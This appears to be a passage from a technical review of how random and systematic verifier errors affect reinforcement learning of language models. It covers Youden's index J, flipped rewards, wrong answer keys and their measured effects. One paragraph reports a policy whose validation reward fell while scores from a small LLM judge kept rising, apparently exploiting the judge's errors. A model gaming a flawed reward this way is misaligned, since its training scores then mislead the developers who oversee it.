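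The order reverses on easy questions. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the lenient verifier rejects only 30 of 1,000 rollouts, all of them wrong. The strict verifier rejects 730, of which 630 are correct. The lenient verifier therefore gives the stronger signal, by the same factors of 2.6 and 1.3. At 50% accuracy the two signals are equally strong. When errors are random, false positives do more harm than false negatives only if the policy fails most of its questions, as it often does early in training or on a difficult dataset.

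### A test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 others for validation. They generated eight rollouts per problem. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped the pass-or-fail results at random, independently for each rollout, at chosen false-positive and false-negative rates. They trained for 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data, without a KL penalty, and averaged five runs for each condition. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

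| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Accuracy improved in every condition with a positive J, barely moved at J = 0 and collapsed at J = −0.1, so the direction of change flipped where the theory predicts. The gains also shrank as J fell. At J = 0.7, the model gained about 73% as much accuracy as it did without added noise in the same number of steps. Even without added noise, some rewards could be wrong because the unit tests could miss errors.

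At a J of 0.3, the model trained with only false negatives finished 1.4 percentage points ahead of the one trained with only false positives, or about eight of the 594 problems. This fits the calculation for hard questions, because the model failed most problems throughout, but the difference is small.

Rad and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how quickly p approaches zero late in training, but it doesn't fit these results. In their equation, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives and 1/t if there are some. The verifier with only false positives should therefore have done better, but it did worse. The equation also describes a policy that already solves a problem almost every time, whereas these models still failed about 85% of theirs. The faster rate also requires very large groups. In a group of eight, a lone rejected answer gets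 an advantage of −2.65 at lowest, so the gap between accepted and rejected answers stops growing as errors become rare. With that limit, the error shrinks as 1/t even for a perfect verifier.

The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the equation predicts. With those error rates, the reversed signal is at most about a tenth as strong as the clean one, whatever the difficulty of the question. Yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points in the time clean training took to raise it by 8.0. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer responses, which received no reward if they ran past the 4,000-token limit. Any correct program cut off by the limit would count as another false negative and push J further below zero. Another possible reason is that the equation treats each question separately, while a real policy uses the same parameters for all of them. A single learned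 behavior, such as leaving out the code, can therefore make the policy fail every problem at once.

### Limits of "rate, not fate"

The experiment supports the prediction about direction better than the one about the endpoint. After 1,410 steps, the noisy runs were still well behind the clean ones. Their accuracy was rising, which is consistent with a shared endpoint, but Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell from runs of this length where the curves would have ended. In practice, developers stop training at a fixed budget, so a policy that needs 1.6 times as many steps finishes with lower accuracy.

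A KL penalty can make the loss permanent, because its pull toward the reference model grows as the policy moves away. If the reference model gives a wrong answer with probability p_ref, the equation becomes:

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × C × [p(1 − p)]² − β × p(1 − p) × [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p_ref/(1 − p_ref))]

C is the factor for the number of reasoning modes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy now stops at an equilibrium where the rewards and the penalty balance, instead of moving all the way to 0 or 1. If J is positive, the equilibrium is below p_ref, so the policy ends up better than the reference model, though a weaker signal leaves it closer to p_ref. If J is zero, the policy returns to p_ref. If J is negative, the policy ends up worse than the reference model, but the penalty prevents a complete collapse.

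For example, suppose the reference model is right 10% of the time, and the penalty is set so that training with a perfect verifier levels off at 90%. With the noisy verifier from the earlier table, whose J is 0.7, training levels off at about 81%. More training would not close that gap, but a weaker penalty would. With a very strong penalty, the policy stays close to the reference model, and its improvement is proportional to J/σ.

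Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had already analyzed GRPO with a KL penalty and no verifier errors. In that analysis, too, the endpoint depends on the reference model, and there can be more than one. Gupta and Joshi use the KL equilibrium to reconcile the theory with experiments in which random flips lowered final accuracy. The experiment on Python problems could not show this effect because Rad and colleagues had set the penalty to zero.

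The optimizer and ratio clipping complicate the prediction about speed. In the equation, each step is proportional to the gradient, the direction of change computed from the advantages. But most training runs, including those of Rad and colleagues, use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. If noise only made every gradient 30% smaller, Adam would largely cancel the reduction. But random errors also make gradients more erratic, and Adam does not remove that variation. Plesner and colleagues therefore caution that a smaller average gradient does not imply a proportionally smaller change in the model.

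Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no first-order effect if the steps are small enough. Plesner and colleagues find that once a token's probability has moved beyond the clipping limits, the average update contains an extra term that does not scale with J. In their main design, with half of all groups inverted, J is zero, so the average update vanishes inside the limits. Outside them, the extra term still pulls the token's probability back toward the permitted range.

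The theory also requires J to be positive on the individual question, because each question has its own p and equation. A verifier with an average J of 0.7 can have a negative J on some questions, such as those with a wrong reference answer, and more training does not average these errors out.

Finally, J can change as the policy changes. The equation allows for this, but J then gives only the current direction of learning, not the endpoint. Egashira and colleagues found that some systematic errors drove the false-positive rate close to 1 during training, and when that rate is 1, J cannot be above zero. Gupta and Joshi report that no comparable theory yet exists for errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

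## What happens when rewards are flipped at random

Like Rad and colleagues, other researchers have tested random errors by flipping some of a reliable verifier's verdicts during training and then evaluating the trained policy with the original verifier. If verdicts on correct and wrong answers are equally likely to be flipped, flipping 40% of them gives a J of 0.2, and flipping 50% gives a J of 0. Some studies flip all the rewards for a question together, while others decide separately for each rollout whether to flip its reward.

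### Inverting whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four rollouts per problem. They used PPO, with a second network's prediction as the baseline for each reward instead of the group average, and omitted the KL penalty. When they chose a problem for flipping, they inverted all four of its rewards.

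The model's accuracy on MATH-500 started at about 5% and peaked at 75.9% with clean rewards and at 72.0% when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions. At lower flip rates, it learned about as fast as without noise and ended at a similar level. Training failed at a 50% flip rate, as the theory predicts for a J of 0. Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated 40% flips but learned noticeably more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B, which was much weaker even with clean rewards, fell to 0% on MATH-500 at a flip rate of 30%.

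Memorization can't explain these results. Performance leveled off within 150 steps of 128 questions each, about a third of the dataset, so the policy was unlikely to have trained on the same inverted question twice.

Lv and colleagues suspected that wrong answers often contain reasoning worth rewarding. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the model for using 40 common reasoning phrases, such as "we know that", while penalizing repetition. Accuracy on MATH-500 still peaked at 70.2%. It later declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space, sometimes after it had already found the right answer.

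This result makes the 40% experiment less impressive. The phrase reward, which carried no information about correctness, produced about 65 of the 71 points that clean training gained. It scored 5.6 points below clean training, and the run with 40% flips scored 3.8 points below. If the phrase reward is a fair baseline, the noise removed about two thirds of the benefit of checking answers.

The same team used the phrases to improve faulty reward models for open-ended requests. They trained three reward models that classified responses as more or less helpful with 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy, then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 requests. The policy from the 85% model beat the policy from the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the policy from the 65% model by 25%. The team calibrated the rewards by adding a small bonus for reasoning phrases in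 the model's thinking when a response scored below 0.5. This cut the 25% gap to 8%. Human graders broadly agreed with GPT-4o.

The bonus can make up for false negatives, but it also goes to responses that deserve a low score, and it doesn't correct false positives. The reward models also differed in more than accuracy. The 65% model scored most responses close to 0.5, so its rewards distinguished less between good and bad responses even when it classified them correctly.

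### Whole groups and single rollouts

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, using 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. A rollout's reward was the share of unit tests it passed, or −0.25 if it contained no code. In the main experiment, they inverted the test results of randomly chosen groups. The table shows the reward on 90 validation problems under the original tests, averaged over six runs at 10% noise and four at every other setting.

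| Groups inverted | J | Best reward in each run | Reward late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.892 | 0.885 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.599 | 0.355 |

Flip rates of up to 20% lower reward by less than one point (0.01) late in training, which is smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The losses become clear at 40%.

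In the 50% runs, the policy still received some useful information because the penalty for missing code was never inverted. It could learn to finish its program within the length limit even when the test results were uninformative. Results varied widely between these runs.

Flipping single verdicts did more damage. Inverting 10% of rollouts separately lowered the best reward from 0.900 to 0.864, a loss of 3.6 points. Inverting 10% of individual test results lowered it to 0.854, a loss of 4.6 points. Each loss is based on two runs. Gupta and Joshi, who cite earlier figures from the same project, give a range of 3.0 to 4.7 points.

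J is 0.8 in all of these 10% experiments, so it can't explain the difference. Plesner and colleagues point out that flipping rewards individually, unlike inverting a whole group, can scramble the ranking within the group, but they don't claim to have shown that this causes the extra loss.

The GRPO formula suggests one way that flipping rewards separately could do more harm than flipping them by group. Late in training, many groups contain only correct programs. Inverting all the rewards in such a group produces no training signal because the rewards stay equal. Flipping each reward separately with 10% probability marks at least one correct program as wrong in 81% of these groups of 16. For pass-or-fail rewards and a policy that is right 90% of the time, separate flips leave about 68% of the advantage gap between correct and incorrect programs that clean rewards would give, compared with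 80% for group flips.

Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite. They inverted the rewards for all answers to a question together because they thought flipping each answer's reward separately would only make rewards sparser and slow learning, with little effect on the final result. That argument covers correct answers that miss their reward but not wrong answers that receive one, and they reported no experiment testing it.

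Other experiments with separate flips found smaller losses. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 on GSM8K for 80 steps, with eight rollouts per question. Clean training raised test accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of rollout rewards flipped, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, so any loss was too small to detect. This fits the explanation above, because far fewer groups are entirely correct at this accuracy, but the model and task also differ.

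The same noise was much more harmful when Hou used the verifier to choose one of 32 finished answers. A perfect verifier would have reached 77.2%, but one with 10% of its verdicts flipped reached 53.1%. A single false positive can decide which answer is chosen, whereas training averages over thousands of verdicts.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) tests false negatives and false positives separately. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 48.4% over six benchmarks without noise, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives, over three runs each. False positives were more harmful, as in the Python experiment by Rad and colleagues.

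Real verifier errors differ from both designs. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* reports a within-group correlation of 0.53, compared with 0 for separate flips and 1 for whole-group inversion. Real errors also rarely invert a group. For example, a checker that can't parse fractions rejects correct answers but doesn't start accepting wrong ones, so every rollout gets a zero and the group has no effect on training. Showing that training tolerates inverted groups is therefore weak evidence that it tolerates a real checker's errors.

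Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that read a program and a test and predicted whether the program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the policy's best validation reward was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, validation reward peaked at 0.704 early in training, then declined while the scores the judge gave kept rising.

Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but the small judge accepted more incorrect ones. The policy trained with the small judge did worse than the policies trained with 40% of groups inverted. The gap between the small judge's scores and the validation reward suggests that its errors were not random, although there was only one run per judge and the researchers didn't identify a particular trick that the policy had learned.

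### Whether more rollouts make up for noise

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra computation can compensate for a poor verifier. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO with a small KL penalty. They varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately from 0% to 50%, flipped rewards independently for each rollout, and sampled 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per question. They ran each model once on each of the 108 combinations of error rates and rollout counts, for one pass through the data.

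More rollouts raised accuracy at every noise level, but never to the level reached with clean rewards. In the equation fitted to the larger model's results, each doubling of the rollouts adds 3.4 percentage points. Raising both error rates to 40% lowers accuracy by 17.8 points, which would take more than five doublings to recover. At 30% the fitted loss is only 1.4 points, so most of the loss occurs as J approaches zero.

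The paper concludes that more computation cannot eliminate the effect of noise, but its appendix shows that extra rollouts can help. The 1.5B model with 30% of rewards flipped and 64 rollouts beat the same model with clean rewards and 4 rollouts. The 0.5B model did the same with 40% flipped. Extra rollouts can therefore compensate for noise when the clean run has a sixteenth as many, but a noisy run still does worse than a clean one with the same number of rollouts.

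"Rate, not fate" is a claim about more training steps, so adding rollouts doesn't quite test it. Extra rollouts make each update less erratic but don't change the number of updates. The appendix shows that noisy runs needed considerably more steps to approach their final accuracy, as the theory predicts. The researchers stopped after one pass because the training reward had leveled off.

The KL penalty could also explain the remaining gap. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in GRPO, this penalty can make the loss from random errors permanent. More rollouts would not remove a gap with this cause.

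Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false negatives hurt more than false positives, but their evidence for this is weak. In their fitted equation, the two errors have almost the same effect. It predicts that 30% false positives alone would raise accuracy by 8.5 points and 30% false negatives alone by 7.8. These predicted gains are probably an artifact of fitting a simple curve to results that fall steeply when both error rates are high. With one run per setting, a difference of less than a point does little to show which error is worse.

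### Where the prediction from J holds

| Study | Model and test | Verdicts flipped | J | Clean result | Noisy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 30% of questions | 0.4 | well below Qwen | 0% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, MBPP | 40% of groups | 0.2 | 0.890 | 0.806 |
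| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, MBPP | 10% of rollouts | 0.8 | 0.900 | 0.864 |
| Hou | OLMo-2 1B, GSM8K | 10% of rollouts | 0.8 | 44.4% | 42.1% and 45.9% |
| Hou | OLMo-2 1B, GSM8K, after 60 steps | 30% of rollouts | 0.4 | 51.7% | 48.1% and 50.1% |

Except for Llama, J correctly predicts the direction of learning. Models improve while J is positive, and training breaks down when it is around zero. J predicts the size of the effect less well. A J of 0.2 should make learning about five times slower for a policy that solves half its problems, yet after 150 steps Qwen2.5-7B came close to the score it reached with clean rewards in the same number of steps. In Hou's runs with a J of 0.4, the policy gained 61% and 83% as much as it did with clean rewards.

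The gap between clean and noisy runs looks small partly because of when it is measured. If the clean run levels off early, the slower noisy run has time to catch up, and a comparison near the end of training hides the delay. Adam may also narrow the gap, since it partly compensates for smaller gradients.

Hou goes further and argues that GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels J exactly. That would be true if noise multiplied every reward by the same factor, but flipped rewards are still 0 or 1. For a policy that is right half the time, their standard deviation is 0.5 with or without symmetric flips, so the division doesn't restore the lost signal.

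The prediction fails most clearly for Llama. With a J of 0.4, it should have learned slowly, but its accuracy fell to zero. One possible cause is its weak start combined with PPO. If a policy is right 10% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of four contain no correct answer. Inverting such a group rewards all four wrong answers, and PPO reinforces them because the rewards exceed the second network's prediction. GRPO would make no update from the group because its rewards are all equal. These PPO updates should cancel out on average, but a run of them could make a weak policy stop producing correct answers, leaving none for training to reinforce.

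Llama-3.1-8B may also be unstable for reasons unrelated to noise. When Plesner and colleagues trained it on MBPP, its final reward was well below its peak even with clean rewards. With rewards inverted in 10% of groups, it peaked at 0.651 and ended at 0.542. Its peak reward did not decline steadily as the flip rate rose, though each noisy setting had only one run.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar weakness to what the model learned before reinforcement learning. The comparison is indirect because the noise in that study came from wrong reference answers rather than randomly flipped rewards. Llama-3.2-3B benefited little from training on such data until the researchers first trained it on more mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning. This suggests that a model's earlier training matters more than its model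 family.

### What "robust" measures

These studies measure robustness differently. Lv and colleagues compare the highest score each run reached, Hou compares accuracy after a fixed number of steps, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues emphasize the final score. None of these scores directly measures how fast a policy learns. A policy that takes three times as long to reach the same accuracy looks fully robust if judged by its highest score, but fragile if judged after a small number of steps.

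The choice between best and final scores matters most when noise is high. In the equations fitted to the 1.5B model on GSM8K, error rates of 40% lower accuracy by 17.8 points at the end of training and by 13.4 points at the best checkpoint (saved version of the model). In the MBPP runs with rewards inverted for half the groups, the average best reward was 0.599 and the average late reward was 0.355.

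At 40% inversion, Plesner and colleagues found that the best pass@1, counting only programs that passed every test, fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, while pass@16 stayed at 89.4%. The policy had become less reliable on a single attempt but could still solve as many problems in 16 attempts.

Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report both the final and the best checkpoint. The best checkpoint is only useful if a developer can identify it, and every experiment here identified it with an accurate verifier that was not used in training. A developer who has only the faulty verifier may not notice when the policy starts to get worse.

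## When the answer key is wrong

A random flip does not carry over to the policy's next attempt at a question, but a wrong reference answer causes the same errors on every attempt. The verifier rejects every correct answer and rewards the same wrong one. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that experiments with random flips are therefore a poor guide to practice, where a rule-based verifier with a fixed key gives the same response the same verdict each time.

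Youden's index shows the difference on a single question. If the key is wrong, the false-negative rate on that question is 100%, which leaves:

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − 1 = −(false-positive rate)

When a problem's label is wrong, J is zero if the policy never gives the listed answer and negative if it does. But if 10% of the labels in a key are wrong and the verifier is otherwise perfect, J still averages between 0.8 and 0.9 across the key.

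### A mistake that the policy shares

In the earlier question, the correct answer is 42 but the key lists 24. Suppose three of eight rollouts reach 42. If none of the other five gives 24, the label is inactive, and its only effect is that the model learns nothing from the question. With a correct key, each of the three correct rollouts would have received an advantage of +1.29.

Now suppose the other five rollouts all make the slip that leads to 24. The verifier accepts them, so each gets +0.77, and each of the three correct rollouts gets −1.29. A correct key would have produced the same numbers with the signs reversed. The wrong label now affects training, and its effect builds up each time the problem is repeated. Once seven rollouts in a group give 24, the last correct one gets −2.65. Once all eight do, the advantages are zero and the mistake is entrenched, because the verifier would reject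 any 42 that appeared later.

A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up in training. Inverting a group's rewards also rewards wrong answers, but it rewards all of them, and the question gets its true rewards most other times it comes up.

How often a wrong label affects training depends on where it came from. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) examines speech recognition, where another model often supplies the transcripts. Under GRPO, a wrong word in a transcript influences the policy in proportion to the chance that a rollout reproduces it. The paper calls this effect "self-limiting rather than self-correcting". That chance is usually small even for a poor model, since two different models tend to make different errors. The protection disappears if the wrong labels are the policy's own mistakes.

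### Active and inactive labels compared

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with both kinds of wrong label. For inactive labels, they replaced the correct answer with a string the model was unlikely to write. For active labels, they replaced it with a wrong answer the model had just given in its rollouts. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model scored 24.8%.

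| Share of wrong labels | Inactive labels | Active labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 90% inactive labels, 80 good questions were enough to raise accuracy by 11 points, but with 90% active labels the policy ended less accurate than it started. At 50%, the two kinds differed by only 0.6 points, less than the theory suggests. The gap was wider on three benchmarks outside mathematics, where accuracy at 50% averaged 57.2% with inactive labels and 49.1% with active ones.

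If inactive labels only waste data, more data should make up for them. With half the labels wrong, using 4,000 problems instead of 800 raised accuracy from 36.1% to 40.5% for inactive labels and from 35.5% to 37.8% for active ones. Lost data cannot explain everything in the table, because accuracy fell by 5.8 points as the share of inactive labels rose from 10% to 30%, but barely changed between 30% and 90%. Chance differences between runs may therefore account for several points.

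The active labels in this experiment also differ from a real answer key. They are harsher because they always match a rollout, but they can change between visits to the same problem, which spreads the reward over several mistakes.

### How other questions help or hurt

In the run with 50% active labels, the policy at first improved on the mislabeled questions too. The most common answer among a question's rollouts became correct on more than 60% of both the clean and the mislabeled questions. The mislabeled ones fell behind only later. Yang and colleagues attribute the early gains to shared parameters, since an update that improves the model's algebra on one question also helps on others. Their method for repairing labels during training, Online Label Refinement, relies on this effect.

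They also derive a critical share of wrong labels, below which correct answers gain ground even on mislabeled questions:

critical share = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and mislabeled questions, and γ measures how strongly an update toward the correct answer on a clean question carries over to a mislabeled one. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 0.5, the critical share of mislabeled questions is one third, and a larger share moves the policy toward the wrong answers. The derivation assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the listed wrong one, so it doesn't cover questions where the policy's most likely answer is the wrong one in the key.

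Shared parameters can also spread an error. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this in a model with about 100,000 parameters that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer on every question, so its false-positive rate never changed. The experiment varied only how many questions accepted the same wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when each question accepted a different wrong answer and 16.0% when all 64 accepted the same one, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

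The reason is that training on a question whose key rejects an answer makes the model less likely to give that answer on all questions, while training on one whose key accepts it makes the model more likely to give it. When Li and colleagues gave every question its own copy of the model, the pattern vanished. With GRPO and groups of eight sampled answers, training began to amplify a wrong answer once the key accepted it for about 27% of the questions.

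This verifier never rejected a correct answer, so it only partly models a wrong key. The mechanism still suggests that isolated errors in a key do less harm than a repeated error, such as always listing only the positive root of an equation. Li and colleagues say the mechanism may explain why earlier studies of faulty rewards disagree, but they have not tested it on language models, where a shared error would be a way of reasoning rather than an identical string.

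### A dataset that was less wrong than it looked

To measure the damage from wrong labels, researchers need labels that are wrong. Zhu and Kang examined a dataset that Shao and colleagues had built for a 2025 experiment on spurious rewards. It paired mathematics problems with answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been marked incorrect, and a model trained on it scored within 5 points of one trained on clean data on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 of these labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had rejected a right answer because it was written in a different form.

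They then rechecked the whole dataset in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro received each problem with its original answer and listed every correct answer.
2. Math-Verify compared the supposedly wrong label with that list.
3. GPT-5 looked for matches that Math-Verify had missed because of formatting.
4. The researchers inspected 100 of GPT-5's judgments by hand, added the errors they found to its instructions and repeated the process with a fresh sample.

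The last sample of 100 contained no errors, so the judge's error rate was estimated at no more than 3%. A mistake by GPT-5 Pro in the first step does little harm, because a false match only removes a usable problem. The procedure removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

The true share of correct labels may have been higher than 16.4%. If it were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 labels would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. Any correct labels that remain would make the measured damage too small.

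### The cost of truly wrong labels

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the remaining problems, using 16 rollouts per problem, three passes through the data and no KL penalty. The model's accuracy was lower than with training on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another American mathematics competition. The tests included AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which appeared after the model and so can't have been in its training data.

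A model rewarded for any boxed answer, whatever its content, scored as high as the model trained on wrong labels, or up to 5.6 points higher. The model trained on wrong labels therefore learned nothing useful from them beyond the answer format.

These results weaken the case for robustness, but correct labels hidden in the data probably explain only part of the earlier finding. In the same paper, the average drop in benchmark scores grows from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. If the drop is roughly proportional to the share of wrong labels, the 16.4% of labels that were correct reduced it by about 1.5 points. The gap on MATH-500 widened by at least 4 points, so other differences between the two experiments probably contributed.

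Even a few wrong labels lower performance, unlike a few random flips. In the Python experiment by Plesner and colleagues, inverting 20% of groups lowered the reward by less than a point. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the kind of noise tested, and say that wrong labels copied from the model's own errors do more harm than random flips. The models and tasks also differ, and small losses are hard to measure. For example, Zhu and Kang put the loss on AIME from 100% wrong labels at 10.0 points in one analysis and 11.4 in another.

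Random labels did even more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced every answer with a random integer from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, even though they trained for only two passes over the data. This is surprising because a random integer rarely matches a rollout's answer, so most of these labels should have no effect on training.

The rare matches may be the cause. If one rollout in a group of 16 happens to match the listed number, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and the others each get −0.26. With no correct labels in the data, these chance matches are the only source of updates. Adam's rescaling can enlarge the updates, and without a KL penalty nothing keeps the policy near its starting point. Zhu and Kang do not test this explanation. It would fit the results of Yang and colleagues, whose policy still improved with 90% inactive labels, because the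 other 10% of questions supplied useful updates.

### Fewer solvable problems and shorter reasoning

Training on wrong labels also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. With one attempt per problem, the model trained on entirely wrong labels did slightly better on average than the untrained model, but with several attempts it did up to 6.1 points worse. The model trained on correct labels beat every other version at every number of attempts.

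Responses also became shorter. On AIME, they averaged 1,343 tokens after clean training and 932 after training on entirely wrong labels. Even 10% wrong labels shortened them by 76 tokens. Zhu and Kang take this as a sign of weaker reasoning, but length is only an indirect measure of reasoning.

They explain the damage as a "confirmation bias loop". The wrong labels came from the model itself, so it could earn rewards by repeating answers it already tended to give. Compared with training on correct labels, its average training reward was about two and a half times as high and its entropy was 9% lower. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so the lower value suggests that it was trying fewer alternatives.

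Both observations fit the example in which five rollouts share a mistake, but they don't prove that the loop caused the lower accuracy. The higher reward follows almost directly from how the researchers chose the labels. A better test would compare these labels with wrong labels from a different model, which the policy would reproduce less often.

The timing supports the explanation. With entirely wrong labels, accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then declined, while the clean run kept improving until about step 600. The policy may have first learned the answer format and then learned to repeat its mistakes. So part of the final gap in accuracy comes from training for too long, but a developer with only the wrong answer key would see the reward rising and have no reason to stop.

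### Five algorithms that did not help

Zhu and Kang next mixed correct and wrong labels equally and tested whether a better algorithm could recover the loss. They compared plain GRPO with five alternatives:

- Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation and corrects a bias related to response length.
- DAPO discards unanimous groups and allows larger increases than decreases in a token's probability.
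- TIS (truncated importance sampling) adds to DAPO a correction for small differences between the software that writes the rollouts and the software that trains on them.
- SAPO (soft adaptive policy optimization) replaces the fixed clipping limits with adaptive ones.
- Forward correction adjusts the rewards for a known error rate, and the researchers supplied the true rate.

None of the five beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all of them finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on clean labels. They didn't improve pass@k either.

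Most of these methods change how far the policy moves after a reward. They were not designed to identify wrong labels, so the wrong answer still gets the reward. DAPO's filter may even concentrate the problem, because it removes inactive labels and keeps the mixed groups that active ones produce. Forward correction is meant for faulty rewards, but it assumes that errors are random, and the errors from a wrong key depend on the question.

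### Human mistakes in a database dataset

Human annotators make different mistakes from the policy, so labels copied from a model's errors may exaggerate the harm that wrong labels do in practice. Zhu and Kang therefore used BIRD, a dataset of English questions that a model must translate into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The verifier runs both the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. If the person who wrote the reference query misread the question, the verifier rejects queries that answer it correctly.

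One researcher reviewed a random sample of 600 training examples and corrected the errors, a second checked each correction, and a third settled the two disagreements. They changed 372 of the 600 examples, or 62%. The team then trained five models on either the original or the corrected examples. The models had 32 to 685 billion parameters, far more than those in most studies of faulty rewards. The test set had errors too, so the team used a version in which the company Arcwise had corrected 161 of the 498 questions.

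All five models scored higher with the corrected examples, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. Forward correction, with the noise rate set to 62%, did not consistently improve on GRPO. It did significantly worse than GRPO on one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the five models scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower with it than when trained on the corrected data.

This is the best evidence that ordinary annotation errors matter, since neither the errors nor the models are artificial. But the correction both removed misleading rewards and increased the number of usable examples from 228 to 600. Zhu and Kang report no run on only the 228 examples that were right from the start, so the gain does not show how many of the bad labels were active. The total gain is enough for a developer deciding whether to pay for corrections, but one deciding whether to delete suspect examples would need that run.

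### Models that tolerated more

Rahman and colleagues reached a milder conclusion, although their labels should have been just as harmful. For each problem they corrupted, they sampled 96 responses from the model and used its most frequent wrong answer as the label. They trained Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters on 2,048 problems in mathematics or science, and on puzzles about graphs and grids.

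With up to 30% wrong labels, most combinations of model and subject scored close to their results with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with as many as 70% wrong labels. Llama models got worse in those subjects at 50%, as did Qwen on the graph puzzles.

The researchers connect this difference to how quickly a model's training reward levels off. They call a run saturated once its reward reaches 99% of its highest value. When trained on eight mathematics problems with correct labels, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to saturate and had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 by then, while Llama-3.2-3B took 55 steps and gained 10.8. Combinations that saturated quickly on correct labels generally tolerated fewer wrong ones.

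Rahman and colleagues think a model whose training reward saturates quickly is memorizing answers, while one whose reward saturates slowly is learning methods that carry over to new problems. A model can memorize wrong answers just as well as right ones. In mathematics, Llama's training reward followed nearly the same curve whatever share of the labels was wrong.

They also had OpenAI's o3 model judge whether the reasoning in each response supported its final answer. In mathematics, the reasoning supported Llama's correct answers much less often than Qwen's, even though Llama's responses were more varied. Each of these measurements used only eight questions, with 16 responses to each.

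Another possible explanation for Llama's similar reward curves is that the wrong label was already a common answer for the model, so it could earn a high reward by giving that answer more often, without memorizing anything new. This would be Zhu and Kang's confirmation loop in a weaker model.

The idea that prior knowledge matters gets stronger support from the earlier finding that Llama-3.2-3B learned best from such labels after extra training on both mathematical text and worked reasoning. With 70% wrong labels, training on worked reasoning alone brought no meaningful improvement, while training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on solutions without reasoning brought a modest one.

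### Where the two studies agree and conflict

The disagreement is partly about what counts as robust. Zhu and Kang compare the results with those of clean training and count a loss of a few points as damage. Rahman and colleagues ask whether the model still improves on its starting point. If a model gains 25 points instead of 30, it is robust by Rahman and colleagues' standard but not by Zhu and Kang's. The two groups also trained their models differently.

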